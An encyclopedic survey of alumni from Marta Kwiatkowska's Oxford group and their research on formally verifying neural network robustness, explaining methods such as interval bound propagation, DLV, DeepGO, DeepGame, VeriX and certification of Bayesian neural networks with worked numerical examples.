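# Alumni of Marta Kwiatkowska's Oxford group in neural network verification research

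## The Oxford group, seven of its alumni and the ideas they share

Researchers in neural network verification use computation to try to prove that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in a stated set, including untested ones. Marta Kwiatkowska, professor of computing systems at the University of Oxford, led one of the first groups to attempt this. Seven people who studied or worked under her between 2014 and 2023 used the group's methods in their later research: Xiaowei Huang, Wenjie Ruan, Min Wu, Matthew Wicker, Luca Laurenti, Andrea Patane and Emanuele La Malfa. Most of them now work at other universities.

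### From probabilistic systems to neural networks

Kwiatkowska had by then spent about two decades on systems that behave partly at random. The University of Oxford's *Semantic, Symbolic and Interpretable Machine Learning* lists computer networks, electronic devices and biological organisms as places where such systems arise. A researcher describes the system as a set of states, with a probability on each step between them, and a program works out how likely some event is. For example, if a radio link loses one message in ten and retries once, a message gets through with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Real models are far larger, but the principle is the same. The program calculates the probability from the whole model instead of estimating it from test runs.

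The University of Oxford's page *Marta Kwiatkowska* lists the doctoral theses she has supervised since 1994. They apply this kind of analysis to wireless protocols, medical devices and DNA nanotechnology. Two of the seven alumni first worked on applications like these. Laurenti wrote his thesis on noise in molecular systems, and Patane published with Kwiatkowska on cardiac pacemakers in 2015, two years before he began his doctorate.

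The group became interested in neural networks around 2016 because of adversarial examples, which are inputs with a slight, often imperceptible, change that makes a network give a wrong answer. Other researchers had reported these in 2013 and 2014, and companies were already planning to put networks into cars. In her Marseille lecture *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, Kwiatkowska (2018) showed dashboard-camera pictures of red traffic lights. After a change to a single pixel, a network classified three of them as green, with 68%, 95% and 78% confidence. The network that won the public challenge on those pictures had 95% accuracy on unseen test data, but accuracy is an average over collected images and does not measure how a network classifies slightly altered versions of them.

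The Oxford group had little earlier work to build on. In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella had encoded an entire network as logical constraints for an automatic solver, but this worked only for about six neurons. Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, handled control networks of 300 nodes, while image classifiers have millions. The Oxford group also could not simply reuse its own tools, because a model of a protocol usually has a finite list of states to check, while the images close to a given photograph form an infinite region in thousands of dimensions. In October 2016 Huang, Kwiatkowska, Sen Wang and Wu released a first solution, a search that covers such a region in finitely many steps.

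### What a certificate proves

In her lecture, Kwiatkowska distinguished falsification from verification. Falsification means searching for adversarial examples. It is useful for attacks, but failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. Verification means proving by computation that a property holds for every case in a stated set. For an image classifier, the set is usually all images within some distance of a given image, and the property is robustness, which means that the label stays the same for every image in the set.

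A small greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If each pixel may stay the same, go one shade darker or go one shade lighter, there are 3 to the power 784 possible images, or roughly a 1 followed by 374 zeros. That is too many to check one by one, so a verifier has to reason about all of them together.

When verification succeeds, it produces a certificate, a computed proof that a stated property holds for one model under stated assumptions. The certificate no longer applies once the network is retrained. It also doesn't show that the network's label is correct, since a perfectly robust network can still label a cat as a dog.

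A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it confirms every true property. A program can easily be sound by always answering "not proved", or complete by always answering "proved", but achieving both usefully takes a lot of computation. On his University of Liverpool page, Huang describes exact verification as NP-hard, meaning that the running time of every known algorithm can grow extremely fast as the network gets larger, and says that it does not scale to production networks. Much of the alumni's work gives up completeness to keep soundness, and some of it offers a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability.

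The group also wanted a numerical measure of robustness, in addition to a yes-or-no answer. The maximum safe radius of an input is the largest distance within which no adversarial example exists. Researchers can bound it from above and below. If a search finds an adversarial example at distance 0.3 from an image, and a verifier proves that nothing within 0.1 changes the label, the maximum safe radius lies between 0.1 and 0.3. More computing time can narrow that range.

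All this depends on how one measures distance. One can add up the changes to all pixels or take only the largest change to any pixel, and two pictures may be close by one measure and far apart by the other. Kwiatkowska conceded that no perfect measure of similarity exists for images and that the group was using conventional ones instead. A certificate for small pixel changes therefore does not cover snow on the lens or a new camera angle, unless someone can also define those as a set of allowed changes.

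### Interval bound propagation

A verifier has to work out what a network can output for a whole region of inputs. Interval bound propagation is among the methods that need the least computation. It passes lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer, and the final limits enclose all the possible outputs.

A single neuron might compute max(0, 2a − b), where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The output rises with a and falls with b, so its smallest value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and its largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both values are positive, so taking the maximum with zero does not change them. These two calculations prove that the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1 for all of the infinitely many pairs (a, b).

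A full layer works the same way. If a neuron computes max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c), its lower limit is the value it gives when each input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and each input with a negative weight is at its upper limit. Swapping these gives the neuron's upper limit. At the last layer, if the lower limit on the score for "stop sign" is above the upper limits on the scores of all the other labels, the limits are a certificate that no allowed change to the image can alter the answer.

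The limits are exact for the single neuron, but they stop being exact once two neurons share their inputs. Suppose a second neuron in the same layer computes max(0, 2a + b), which lies between 0.9 and 1.5, and an output neuron subtracts the first result from the second. The terms in a cancel, so the true answer is 2b, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Interval bound propagation keeps only the two ranges and doesn't track that both came from the same a and b. It therefore computes a lower limit of 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and an upper limit of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. The output could reach −0.2 only if a were 0.4 in one neuron and 0.6 in the other at the same time.

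After two layers, the computed range is three times as wide as the true one. Each further layer starts from the inflated range and adds more slack, so in a deep network the limits can be so wide that they are consistent with any label. The method is still sound, because the true range always lies inside the computed one, but it is not complete. In the example, the output does stay above 0.1, but the computed lower limit of −0.2 is too low to prove it.

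One remedy is to cut the input region into pieces. Halving the ranges of both a and b gives four smaller boxes, and their computed ranges together run from 0 to 0.8. That is better, but confirming the property takes finer cuts. With two inputs this takes almost no computation, but with 784 pixels, halving every range once produces 2 to the power 784 boxes. Other methods keep track of how neurons depend on one another, which takes more computation per layer but loses less precision.

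The technique is also used well beyond image classifiers. Wicker, Laurenti and Patane put ranges on a network's weights as well as its inputs. In 2021, Frederik Mathiesen released a bound propagation library, which TU Delft lists among the outputs of Laurenti's team.

### Where the seven went

Laurenti, Wu, Patane, Wicker and La Malfa did their DPhils (Oxford's name for a PhD) under Kwiatkowska. Huang and Ruan joined the group as postdocs, Huang after working at the University of New South Wales and Ruan after earning a doctorate from the University of Adelaide. Four of the five students stayed on as postdocs, so some of the dates below overlap. Wu, for example, submitted a thesis and started a postdoc in the group in October 2019, according to the Oxford page *Min Wu*.

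The group's funding shifted towards neural networks after its research did. A mobile robotics grant funded Ruan and Huang, and a European Research Council project on software verification also funded Huang. Laurenti, Patane, Wicker and La Malfa worked on a later project funded by the same council. The University of Oxford's *From FUNction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning* gives the instability of deep neural networks as one reason for that project.

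Huang has built the largest operation. He founded the Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (TACPS) Laboratory at Liverpool, which aims for every AI system used in a safety-critical setting to come with a certificate. He also coordinates RobustifAI, a €9.3 million European project with 18 partners. Wu works with Clark Barrett at Stanford and belongs to the Stanford Center for AI Safety, according to Wu's page *Min Wu PhD*. Wicker was a lecturer at Imperial College London and held a research post at the Alan Turing Institute when he gave the seminar *Proving the Robustness of Learning Algorithms* (2025) at the STAI CDT, a British doctoral training centre for safe and trusted AI. Patane is an assistant professor at Trinity College Dublin and is particularly interested in healthcare.

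Laurenti is a tenure-track assistant professor at TU Delft and co-directs its HERALD lab with Arkady Zgonnikov, according to the university's page *Dr. L. (Luca) Laurenti*. The lab works on automated driving among human drivers and pedestrians, and combines machine learning, cognitive modelling and control theory, according to TU Delft's *HERALD Lab*. His biography in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) also lists a laboratory at AI4I, an Italian institute for industrial AI.

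Ruan describes himself as a lecturer at Lancaster University on an undated page from after his Oxford post ended in 2019. The evidence for a later move to Liverpool is second-hand. Tianle Zhang, his doctoral student, places Ruan's Trustworthy AI Lab there on the page *Tianle Zhang*. Zhang was also working for Huang at the time, a job that Huang dates to 2023–24. The last firm date for La Malfa is that of the thesis, *On robustness for natural language processing* (2023). The University of Oxford's page *Emanuele La Malfa* still gives an office address in the computer science department, but no job title.

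| Name | Role at Oxford | Oxford thesis | Posts since, latest last | Laboratory or centre | Source and date of latest post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaowei Huang | Postdoc, 2015–17 | None | Professor and Head of Artificial Intelligence in his school, Liverpool | TACPS Lab (founder) | University of Liverpool, April 2026 |
| Wenjie Ruan | Postdoc, 2017–19 | None | Lecturer, Lancaster; later probably Liverpool | Trustworthy AI Lab | Ruan, undated (Lancaster); Zhang, about 2023–24 (Liverpool) |
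| Min Wu | DPhil, 2015–20; postdoc, 2019–21 | *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* | Postdoctoral scholar, Stanford | Stanford Center for AI Safety; Stanford Center for Automated Reasoning | Wu, 2026 |
| Matthew Wicker | DPhil, 2018–22; postdoc, 2021–22 | *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* | Lecturer, Imperial College London | Alan Turing Institute (research associate) | STAI CDT, February 2025 |
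| Luca Laurenti | DPhil, 2014–18; postdoc, 2019–21 | *Noise and Predictability in Molecular Systems* | Tenure-track assistant professor, TU Delft | HERALD (co-director); a laboratory at AI4I (head) | *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, March 2026 |
| Andrea Patane | DPhil, 2017–21; postdoc, 2020–21 | *On the Adversarial Robustness of Gaussian Processes* | Assistant professor, Trinity College Dublin | School of Computer Science and Statistics | Trinity College Dublin, undated |
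| Emanuele La Malfa | DPhil, 2019–23 | *On Robustness for Natural Language Processing* | Not known | Not known | La Malfa, 2023 (thesis only) |

Huang, Ruan and Wu studied guarantees around a single input. Huang and Wu co-wrote the 2017 paper that began this line of work, all three co-wrote another in 2019, and in 2020 they published a game-based method with Wicker, then a doctoral student. Wicker worked mainly with Laurenti and Patane. The Trinity College Dublin list includes six papers the three co-wrote from 2019 to 2022, most of them on Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of fixed numbers. La Malfa applied robustness research to text and worked with members of both groups. Wu and Laurenti were co-authors on a 2020 paper that computes safe radii for text classifiers, and Wicker on a 2022 paper about linguistic structure in networks.

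Several of these ties continued after Oxford. Wicker and Patane published together in 2025 on networks that run at reduced numerical precision. Laurenti and Patane have a 2026 journal paper with Morteza Lahijanian, another former Oxford postdoc. Rajarshi Roy moved from Kwiatkowska's group to Huang's in 2025. Alumni also now work with inventors of a competing method, Reluplex, which Kwiatkowska presented in 2018 as the one to outperform. Wu works for one of them, Barrett, and the group of another, Katz, is a partner in Huang's RobustifAI.

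## Guarantees around a single input: Huang, Ruan and Wu

At Oxford, Huang, Ruan and Wu studied how far an input can change before a network's answer does. They built the tools DLV, DeepGO and DeepGame, which cover the region around an input with finitely many checks.

### DLV: searching layer by layer

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) introduced DLV (Deep Learning Verification). The user supplies an image, a region around it in which every image should get the same label, and a set of small allowed changes. DLV applies these changes one after another until it leaves the region, and checks the label at every step. If the label changes, DLV has found an adversarial example. Otherwise, it reports that the network is safe for that image, region and set of changes.

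However, the search could step over an adversarial example. The paper's main theorem assumes minimal steps, so small that no finer step would reveal a different label. With minimal steps, a complete search finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal steps is impractical, so DLV instead refines its steps as it moves deeper into the network.

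To do this, DLV treats the values of the neurons in a layer as the coordinates of a point. It then uses Z3, a solver that finds values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints. Z3 looks for a region in the next layer that covers the current one, and for steps there fine enough to reproduce each current step as a chain of smaller ones. DLV searches the new region and moves on to the next layer.

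A toy network that takes two inputs and labels points as above or below a curve shows why this helps. Around the point (3.59, 1.11), DLV checked eight neighbours one unit step away and found no change of label, although the region contained points with the other label. In the first hidden layer, DLV took finer steps, and one of them led to a point with the wrong label.

The group also ran DLV on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. For one photograph of a street sign, DLV changed 6,346 neuron values in the second layer and the label became "bird house". For another, it varied 20,000 values, found no change in the label, and reported the network safe. But that layer has 3,211,264 values, so DLV had varied only about 0.6% of them. DLV also splits the values into groups and assumes that the groups act independently, to avoid trying every combination. The result for VGG16 is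 therefore much weaker than a proof about the whole region around the photograph. Even so, the running time grows exponentially with the number of groups, and the paper calls the computation prohibitive for larger images.

Later work at Oxford replaced the assumption of minimal steps with one that is easier to check. Huang, Ruan and others write in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that a Lipschitz constant is enough to guarantee minimal steps.

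### DeepGO: limiting how fast the output can change

If a function has a Lipschitz constant K, its outputs for two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most K × d. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) proved in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* that several common types of layer have such a constant, and based DeepGO on this result.

Suppose that one pixel can take any value from 0 to 1. Define the safety margin as the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, so that the network is right wherever the margin is positive. Let K = 2 for this margin, and suppose that running the network gives margins of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.9 at the points 0, 0.5 and 1. Between two neighbouring points, the margin is at least their average minus K times half the gap:

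- between 0 and 0.5, at least (1.2 + 0.7)/2 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.45
- between 0.5 and 1, at least (0.7 + 0.9)/2 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.3

Both numbers are positive, so three runs of the network prove that the whole segment is safe. The formula works because the margin can fall at a rate of at most 2 from either measured end. Lines falling at that rate from the two ends meet at the lowest value the margin could have.

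DeepGO next measures the margin where the lowest pair of lines meets, here at the point 0.7. If the margin there is 0.8, the lower limits on both sides rise to 0.55, and the lowest limit for the whole segment is now 0.45. The smallest margin measured so far is an upper limit on the true minimum. DeepGO keeps measuring new points until the upper and lower limits are as close as the user wants.

The proof is invalid if K is too small, but a larger K can require more measurements. With K = 4, the same three measurements would give lower limits of −0.05 and −0.2, which are too low to prove anything. DeepGO can estimate K while it runs by multiplying the steepest slope it has measured by a factor above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that the search still converges, but their argument relies on infinitely many measurements, and a real run stops after finitely many. In the example, the steepest measured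 slope is 1, so a factor of 1.5 would give K = 1.5. The true limit is 2, so DeepGO's lower limits would not be sound.

When several pixels can change, DeepGO nests the searches. For each value it tries for the first pixel, it looks for the worst value of the second, and so on. At ten measurements per pixel, two pixels need 100 runs and eight need 100 million. An adaptive version needs fewer runs, but Ruan and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. The difficulty depends on how many inputs may change, not on how many neurons the network has, while the reverse is true for solvers like Reluplex.

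On six networks with only two inputs, DeepGO took about 5 seconds on average on a laptop, while Reluplex, running on a much stronger machine, timed out on four of them. In tests on images of digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, Ruan and colleagues let only 8 of the 196 pixels vary. For one image of a zero, the confidence in the correct label stayed between 74.36% and 99.98% whatever values those eight pixels took, so the network was safe against those changes. For an image of a nine and a deeper network, the confidence could fall to 1.8%.

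### DeepGame: closing in from both sides

Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, used Lipschitz constants to approximate the maximum safe radius. They considered a grid of images around the original, with pixel values spaced τ apart. If the margin at every grid image is large enough compared with the Lipschitz constants, any adversarial example between grid images has an adversarial grid image nearby. The distance to the nearest adversarial grid image then exceeds the true radius by at most half a cell's diagonal.

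For a 784-pixel image of a digit and straight-line distance, half the diagonal is ½ × √784 × τ = 14τ. To get within 0.1 of the true radius, τ has to be about 0.007, which means roughly 140 possible values for each pixel.

Since no program could check every image on such a grid, DeepGame treats the search as a game. One player picks a part of the image, and the other changes a pixel in it by τ. To find the maximum safe radius, the players cooperate to reach an adversarial example with as little change as possible. Two algorithms work on the game:

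- Monte Carlo tree search plays out random moves and spends more time on promising ones. Every adversarial example it finds is an upper limit on the grid's answer.
- A*, a shortest-path algorithm, works outwards from the original image and rules out adversarial examples at small distances. It uses the Lipschitz constants to estimate the remaining distance without ever overestimating it, and so provides a lower limit.

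The players can also compete, in which case the first tries to pick parts of the image that are hard to attack. This tests whether restricting changes to certain parts would keep the label safe. Wu and colleagues split a photograph of a ship into ten parts. After three rounds, they knew that an attacker allowed to change the image by more than 1.75 could change the label through any part, while at 0.48 at least one part was still safe.

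DeepGame's Monte Carlo tree search found adversarial examples about as close to the original as those found by attack methods with no guarantees. The lower limits from A* were much weaker. For one image of a four, the nearest adversarial example after a few rounds was at distance 2.84, but A* had proved safety only up to 0.012, which is equivalent to changing one pixel by about 3 of 255 grey levels. Rounds of A* slowed from minutes to hours as the search grew. For a fixed number of rounds, the gap between the nearest example found and the distance proved safe widened as more pixels were allowed to change.

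### From proofs to statistics at Liverpool

Searching over fewer numbers can reduce the computation such searches need. Ruan and Huang did this with Fu Wang and Peipei Xu in GeoRobust, published in 2023, which deals with geometric changes such as rotation. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, but a rotation needs only one number, the angle. In *Algorithmic Perspectives on Machine Learning Safety*, Huang describes how GeoRobust rescales each setting to run from 0 to 1, then repeatedly divides the resulting space to find the worst combination. A guarantee about geometric changes is also more relevant to a camera, which is more likely to tilt than to have its pixels changed individually. Huang's University of Liverpool page lists further work on this kind of optimisation up to 2025.

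Most of the lab's other work does not use exhaustive search. DeepConcolic, for example, is a testing tool. Standards for aircraft and car software require engineers to show that their tests exercise the structure of the program, and the lab adapted this idea to networks. One of the tool's criteria requires tests in which simple features in one layer cause a change in a more complex feature in the next. DeepConcolic alternates between running the network on a real input and computing a new input that would exercise an untested part. Like other kinds of falsification, it can find errors but cannot rule them out, even with full coverage.

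The lab also worked on generalisation bounds, which limit the error on unseen data. They are not about attacks on a particular image. In the PAC-Bayesian version, one compares the probability distribution over weights chosen before training with the distribution after it. A common form of the bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

true error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples and KL measures how far the distribution has moved. With 60,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and KL = 5,000, the added term is about 0.20, so even a network with no training errors could be wrong on a fifth of new images. With KL = 500 it is about 0.07. Huang's lab found that the similarity between the weights of different neurons affects this term, and used it to tighten the bound. Huang still describes the bounds as loose for large models.

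Huang calls the next step, statistical guarantees, "the practical sweet spot". One method is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the label the network chooses most often. If noise with standard deviation σ gives that label with probability p, the majority label cannot change within a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the distance is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The method only requires running the network, so it works for very large networks. But the program has to estimate p from samples, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is false. The guarantee also applies only to the majority label, not to the original network's output.

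Another method is conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of one. Held-out examples determine how large the sets must be to contain the correct label for, say, 90% of new inputs. This guarantee is usually an average over inputs, so Huang's page overstates it by describing both methods as giving certificates for each input. It also assumes that new inputs resemble the held-out ones, an assumption that an attacker can break.

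The lab has also moved from guarantees for networks to safety cases for whole systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the SOLITUDE project, which began in 2020 with funding from the British defence laboratory Dstl, the lab developed a safety case for an autonomous underwater vehicle. The lab's safety cases combine hazard analysis, testing, verification and monitoring during operation.

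This kind of argument needs an operational profile, an estimate of how often the system will receive each kind of input. Suppose a vehicle's classifier fails on 0.1% of images in clear water and 10% in murky water, and 1% of its images come from murky water. The overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.2%. If murky water instead accounts for 5% of images, the rate is about 0.6%, so a wrong estimate of where the vehicle will go can make the calculated failure rate wrong even when the robustness proofs are correct.

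Huang's lab still studies exact methods. In 2025 it published work on training networks to be easier to verify, and on patches that guarantee robustness around an input without modifying the original network.

### VeriX: from proofs to explanations

At Stanford, Wu used verification to explain a network's answers. VeriX, which Wu published with Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett in 2023, finds a set of pixels in an image such that, as long as they stay the same, no change of up to a chosen size ε to the other pixels can alter the label. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska had used a similar definition of an explanation for text in 2021.

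VeriX goes through the pixels one at a time, using a verifier to check whether the label would stay the same if that pixel and all the pixels already released could vary by up to ε. If the verifier proves this, VeriX releases the pixel. Otherwise the pixel becomes part of the explanation.

The explanation depends on the order in which VeriX considers the pixels. Suppose the safety margin is 0.25, and varying pixels a, b and c can lower it by up to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. If VeriX starts with a and b, it can release both, since the margin is still at least 0.05, and the explanation is c alone. If it starts with c, it can release c, but the margin could then be as low as 0.05, so it has to keep both a and b. Each explanation is minimal in the sense that VeriX can't release any more pixels, but one is twice as large as the other.

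In *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) improved the order in which VeriX+ tries to release pixels. They use bound propagation to estimate how much each pixel can lower the score of the chosen label, and start with the least influential pixels. For some networks they use the library by Mathiesen, from Laurenti's team in Delft. To save time, VeriX+ also tries to release pixels in large batches, and splits a batch in half only if the proof fails. The table gives averages for three convolutional networks, which classify digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

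| Network | Pixels in explanation, VeriX | Pixels in explanation, VeriX+ | Seconds, VeriX | Seconds, VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 105.7 | 100.8 | 439.2 | 42.0 |
| GTSRB | 569.0 | 355.8 | 1,897.6 | 251.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 664.8 | 553.5 | 1,617.0 | 371.1 |

The time falls by 77% to 90%. The explanations shrink by about 37% for traffic signs but only 5% for digits.

Wu and colleagues used the size of an explanation to detect images unlike those the digit classifier was trained on. When they gave it photographs and traffic signs, the explanations tended to be much larger than for digits. This worked better than looking for low confidence.

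VeriX+ also keeps a pixel in the explanation if the verifier runs out of time, so some of the pixels may not matter, and hard proofs make explanations larger. Wu and colleagues say that the method does not yet scale to contemporary large models, and that there is no consensus on whether a smaller explanation is better.

### How much the certificates cover

A deployed system will almost never see an image within the certified radius of a test image. Researchers therefore usually report certified robustness, the share of test images for which a verifier finds a proof, to indicate how the network will do on new images. This is a statistical estimate, even if each proof is exact. If a verifier certifies 54 of 100 images, the usual 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

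The share also depends on chance during training. For *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They stopped training each network at about 99.4% accuracy. They ran α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025, on 100 images per network. When each pixel could change by up to 0.007, or just under 2 of 255 grey levels, the average certified robustness was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy.

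Part of this spread probably comes from the choice of radius. The average fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so networks that differ slightly in how far they are robust can have very different scores. But the spread was also large, at 11.8 points, on a second task, spotting frost in images of Mars.

A developer could train several networks and keep the one with the best score. Each certificate would still be valid, but it is less clear whether the advantage carries over to new images. Le and Cao split their test images in half and compared the networks' scores on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on the Mars images.

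They also surveyed 11 papers that reported gains in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points, none with confidence intervals, and concluded that such gains are unconvincing. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because they trained their own networks in the ordinary way, while many of the surveyed papers use training methods designed for certification, whose results may vary less. Their work is still a good reason to report results for several seeds.

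A verifier's software can also be unsound because computers round numbers, while the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic. Le and Cao cite a 2025 benchmark that Edoardo Manino and colleagues designed to expose this problem. On it, 3% of verifiers' verdicts were wrong.

How large a network researchers can certify depends mostly on whether they design it for certification. Le and Cao used networks with four layers and images of 28 × 28 pixels to keep verification manageable, and allowed up to five minutes per proof. A 2026 paper they surveyed, by Kai Hu and colleagues, presents LipNeXt, which extends certification based on Lipschitz constants to models with a billion parameters. In this approach, researchers build the network so that its Lipschitz constant is small and known in advance. They can then certify an input by running the network once. For example, if the margin is 0.8 and can fall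 by at most 2 per unit of distance, the label is safe up to a distance of 0.4. DeepGO relied on the same inequality, but had to apply it to networks that were not designed for verification.

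## Guarantees over uncertain weights and over training: Wicker, Laurenti and Patane

Huang, Ruan and Wu studied how changes to the input affect a network with fixed weights. At Oxford, Wicker, Laurenti and Patane let the weights vary as well as the input, in work on Bayesian neural networks. Wicker's group at Imperial later used the same calculation to follow a network through training.

### Two kinds of robustness

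Training a Bayesian neural network starts with a probability distribution over the weights and updates it with Bayes' rule, which makes weights that fit the training data well more likely. The updated distribution, called the posterior, describes many networks. The model's prediction is the average of their predictions, and wide variation among them is a sign that the model is uncertain.

No one can compute the posterior exactly for a realistic network, so any certificate applies to an approximation of it. Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a normal one, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws many sample networks from the posterior.

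Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives a safe output for every allowed input. They later called this probabilistic robustness. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, added decision robustness, which holds if the averaged output is safe for every allowed input.

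The two can conflict. Suppose a classifier has two labels, and after some change to the input, 60% of the sampled networks give the correct label a probability of 0.51 while the other 40% give it 0. Most of the networks are right, but the average probability is 0.31, so the model gives the wrong answer. If instead 40% of the networks give the correct label a probability of 1 and 60% give it 0.45, most are wrong, but the average is 0.67, so the model is right.

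### Proving safety for a box of weights

In a simple example, a network has a single weight w and outputs w × x. The weight is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, x can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, and an output above 0.5 is safe. If w lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the smallest possible output is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so every such w is safe. That range covers two standard deviations on either side of the mean, so the probability of safety is at least about 0.95.

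The true probability is much higher, because any w above 0.556 is safe. Checking a wider range of w can bring the proved probability closer to it. For w from 0.6 to 1.4, the smallest output is 0.54 and the proved probability rises to 0.9999. For w from 0.5 to 1.5, the smallest output is 0.45, so the check fails and the range adds nothing to the proved probability.

For a full network, the method draws a set of weights from the posterior and builds a box around it, with a range for each weight. It uses interval bound propagation to pass the box and the input region through the network together. If all possible outputs are safe, it keeps the box. The total probability of the boxes it keeps, counting any overlap only once, is a lower limit on probabilistic robustness. Boxes in which every network is unsafe provide an upper limit in the same way.

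Each box has to cover a useful share of the probability, which is difficult when there are many weights. When the weights are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its ranges. A range of two standard deviations on either side of the mean covers 95% of the probability for one weight, but only about 1% for 100 weights together. With a million weights, even five standard deviations cover only 56%. The ranges therefore have to be wide compared with the posterior's spread, yet narrow enough for the proof to succeed.

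For decision robustness, the method includes unsafe boxes too. It weights the worst output in each box by the box's probability, adds up the results, and assumes the worst possible output for the probability that no box covers. If the boxes cover 95% of the probability and the correct label's probability is at least 0.8 in all of them, the correct label's average probability is at least 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.76.

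### What the Oxford experiments certified

In the 2020 paper, Wicker and colleagues tested a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons that advises pilots on avoiding a collision. They proved in 136 seconds that, with a probability of at least 97.4%, the network recommends a descent throughout a given set of situations. Linear bound propagation, which encloses each neuron between sloping lines instead of constants, raised this lower bound to 98.0% but took 723 seconds. For two properties that rule out a particular recommendation, both methods proved a probability of at least 99.99%.

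For a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, they proved a probability above 0.9 on more than half of 100 test images of digits, but they let each pixel change by only 0.001. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary image file, so the certified region contains no other image that such a file could store. For networks with one hidden layer, they let each pixel change by 0.025, or about six grey levels.

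The 2023 paper reached a more useful radius of 2 grey levels on colour pictures of traffic signs, using a network of 471,000 parameters trained to resist attacks. For one speed-limit sign, the averaged probability of the correct label stayed at 0.81 or more. The paper also certified uncertainty for a nonsense sign. No label could reach a probability of 0.75 anywhere in the region, so a system that requires that much confidence would always decline to answer.

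The 2024 version of the paper extended the tests to medical images and driving, with inputs of more than 16,000 values. It also compared ways of approximating the posterior. On another collision-avoidance task, a single box around a variational sample could be enough to prove a probability of 0.8. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needed far more samples, because its posterior is a list of separate networks and each check covers only one. Some models were provably uncertain about random noise, but not about more structured images from outside the training data.

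### Are Bayesian networks naturally robust?

In 2020, Wicker, Laurenti and Patane also co-wrote a paper, with Ginevra Carbone as first author, containing a theorem that suggested Bayesian neural networks might resist many attacks without special training. The theorem is about attacks that use gradients to calculate which small change to the input would increase the network's error fastest, and then make that change.

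Training data usually fill only a thin slice of the space of possible inputs and barely constrain how a network behaves outside it. If every training example has x₂ = 0, a network with the score x₁ + c × x₂ fits the data equally well for any c. Ordinary training ends with one value, perhaps c = 3, and an attacker can lower the score by making x₂ negative. A Bayesian neural network keeps all the values of c. If c and −c are equally likely, their effects cancel, and the average score is just x₁. The averaged gradient then gives an attacker no useful direction for changing x₂, even though almost every individual network is vulnerable.

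The theorem assumes infinite data, infinitely wide networks and perfect training. Wicker and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that it gives no concrete limit within which a particular network is safe. A gradient of zero at one input also doesn't rule out adversarial examples that an attacker could find by other means.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, tested the claim that Bayesian neural networks are robust in practice and rejected it. They used fairly simple attacks against three uses of these networks: predicting labels, detecting adversarial examples by their uncertainty, and detecting inputs unlike the training data. Networks trained with the best approximate methods and those trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were all highly vulnerable. Feng and colleagues also reported conceptual and experimental errors in earlier work claiming inherent robustness.

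This does not contradict the theorem, since no real network meets its conditions, but it means that nobody should rely on the theorem for a real system. The 2023 paper cites evidence that networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo tend to be more robust than ordinary ones, but some of them may still be easy to attack. The certificates are more reliable because they don't assume that Bayesian networks are robust.

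### Abstract Gradient Training: enclosing every possible training run

A box of weights can also describe the possible effects of data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with a network's training data. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) compute a "reachable parameter set" that contains the weights of every model training could produce under allowed changes to the data. They can then check a prediction against the whole set, much as the Oxford method does with a box from the posterior.

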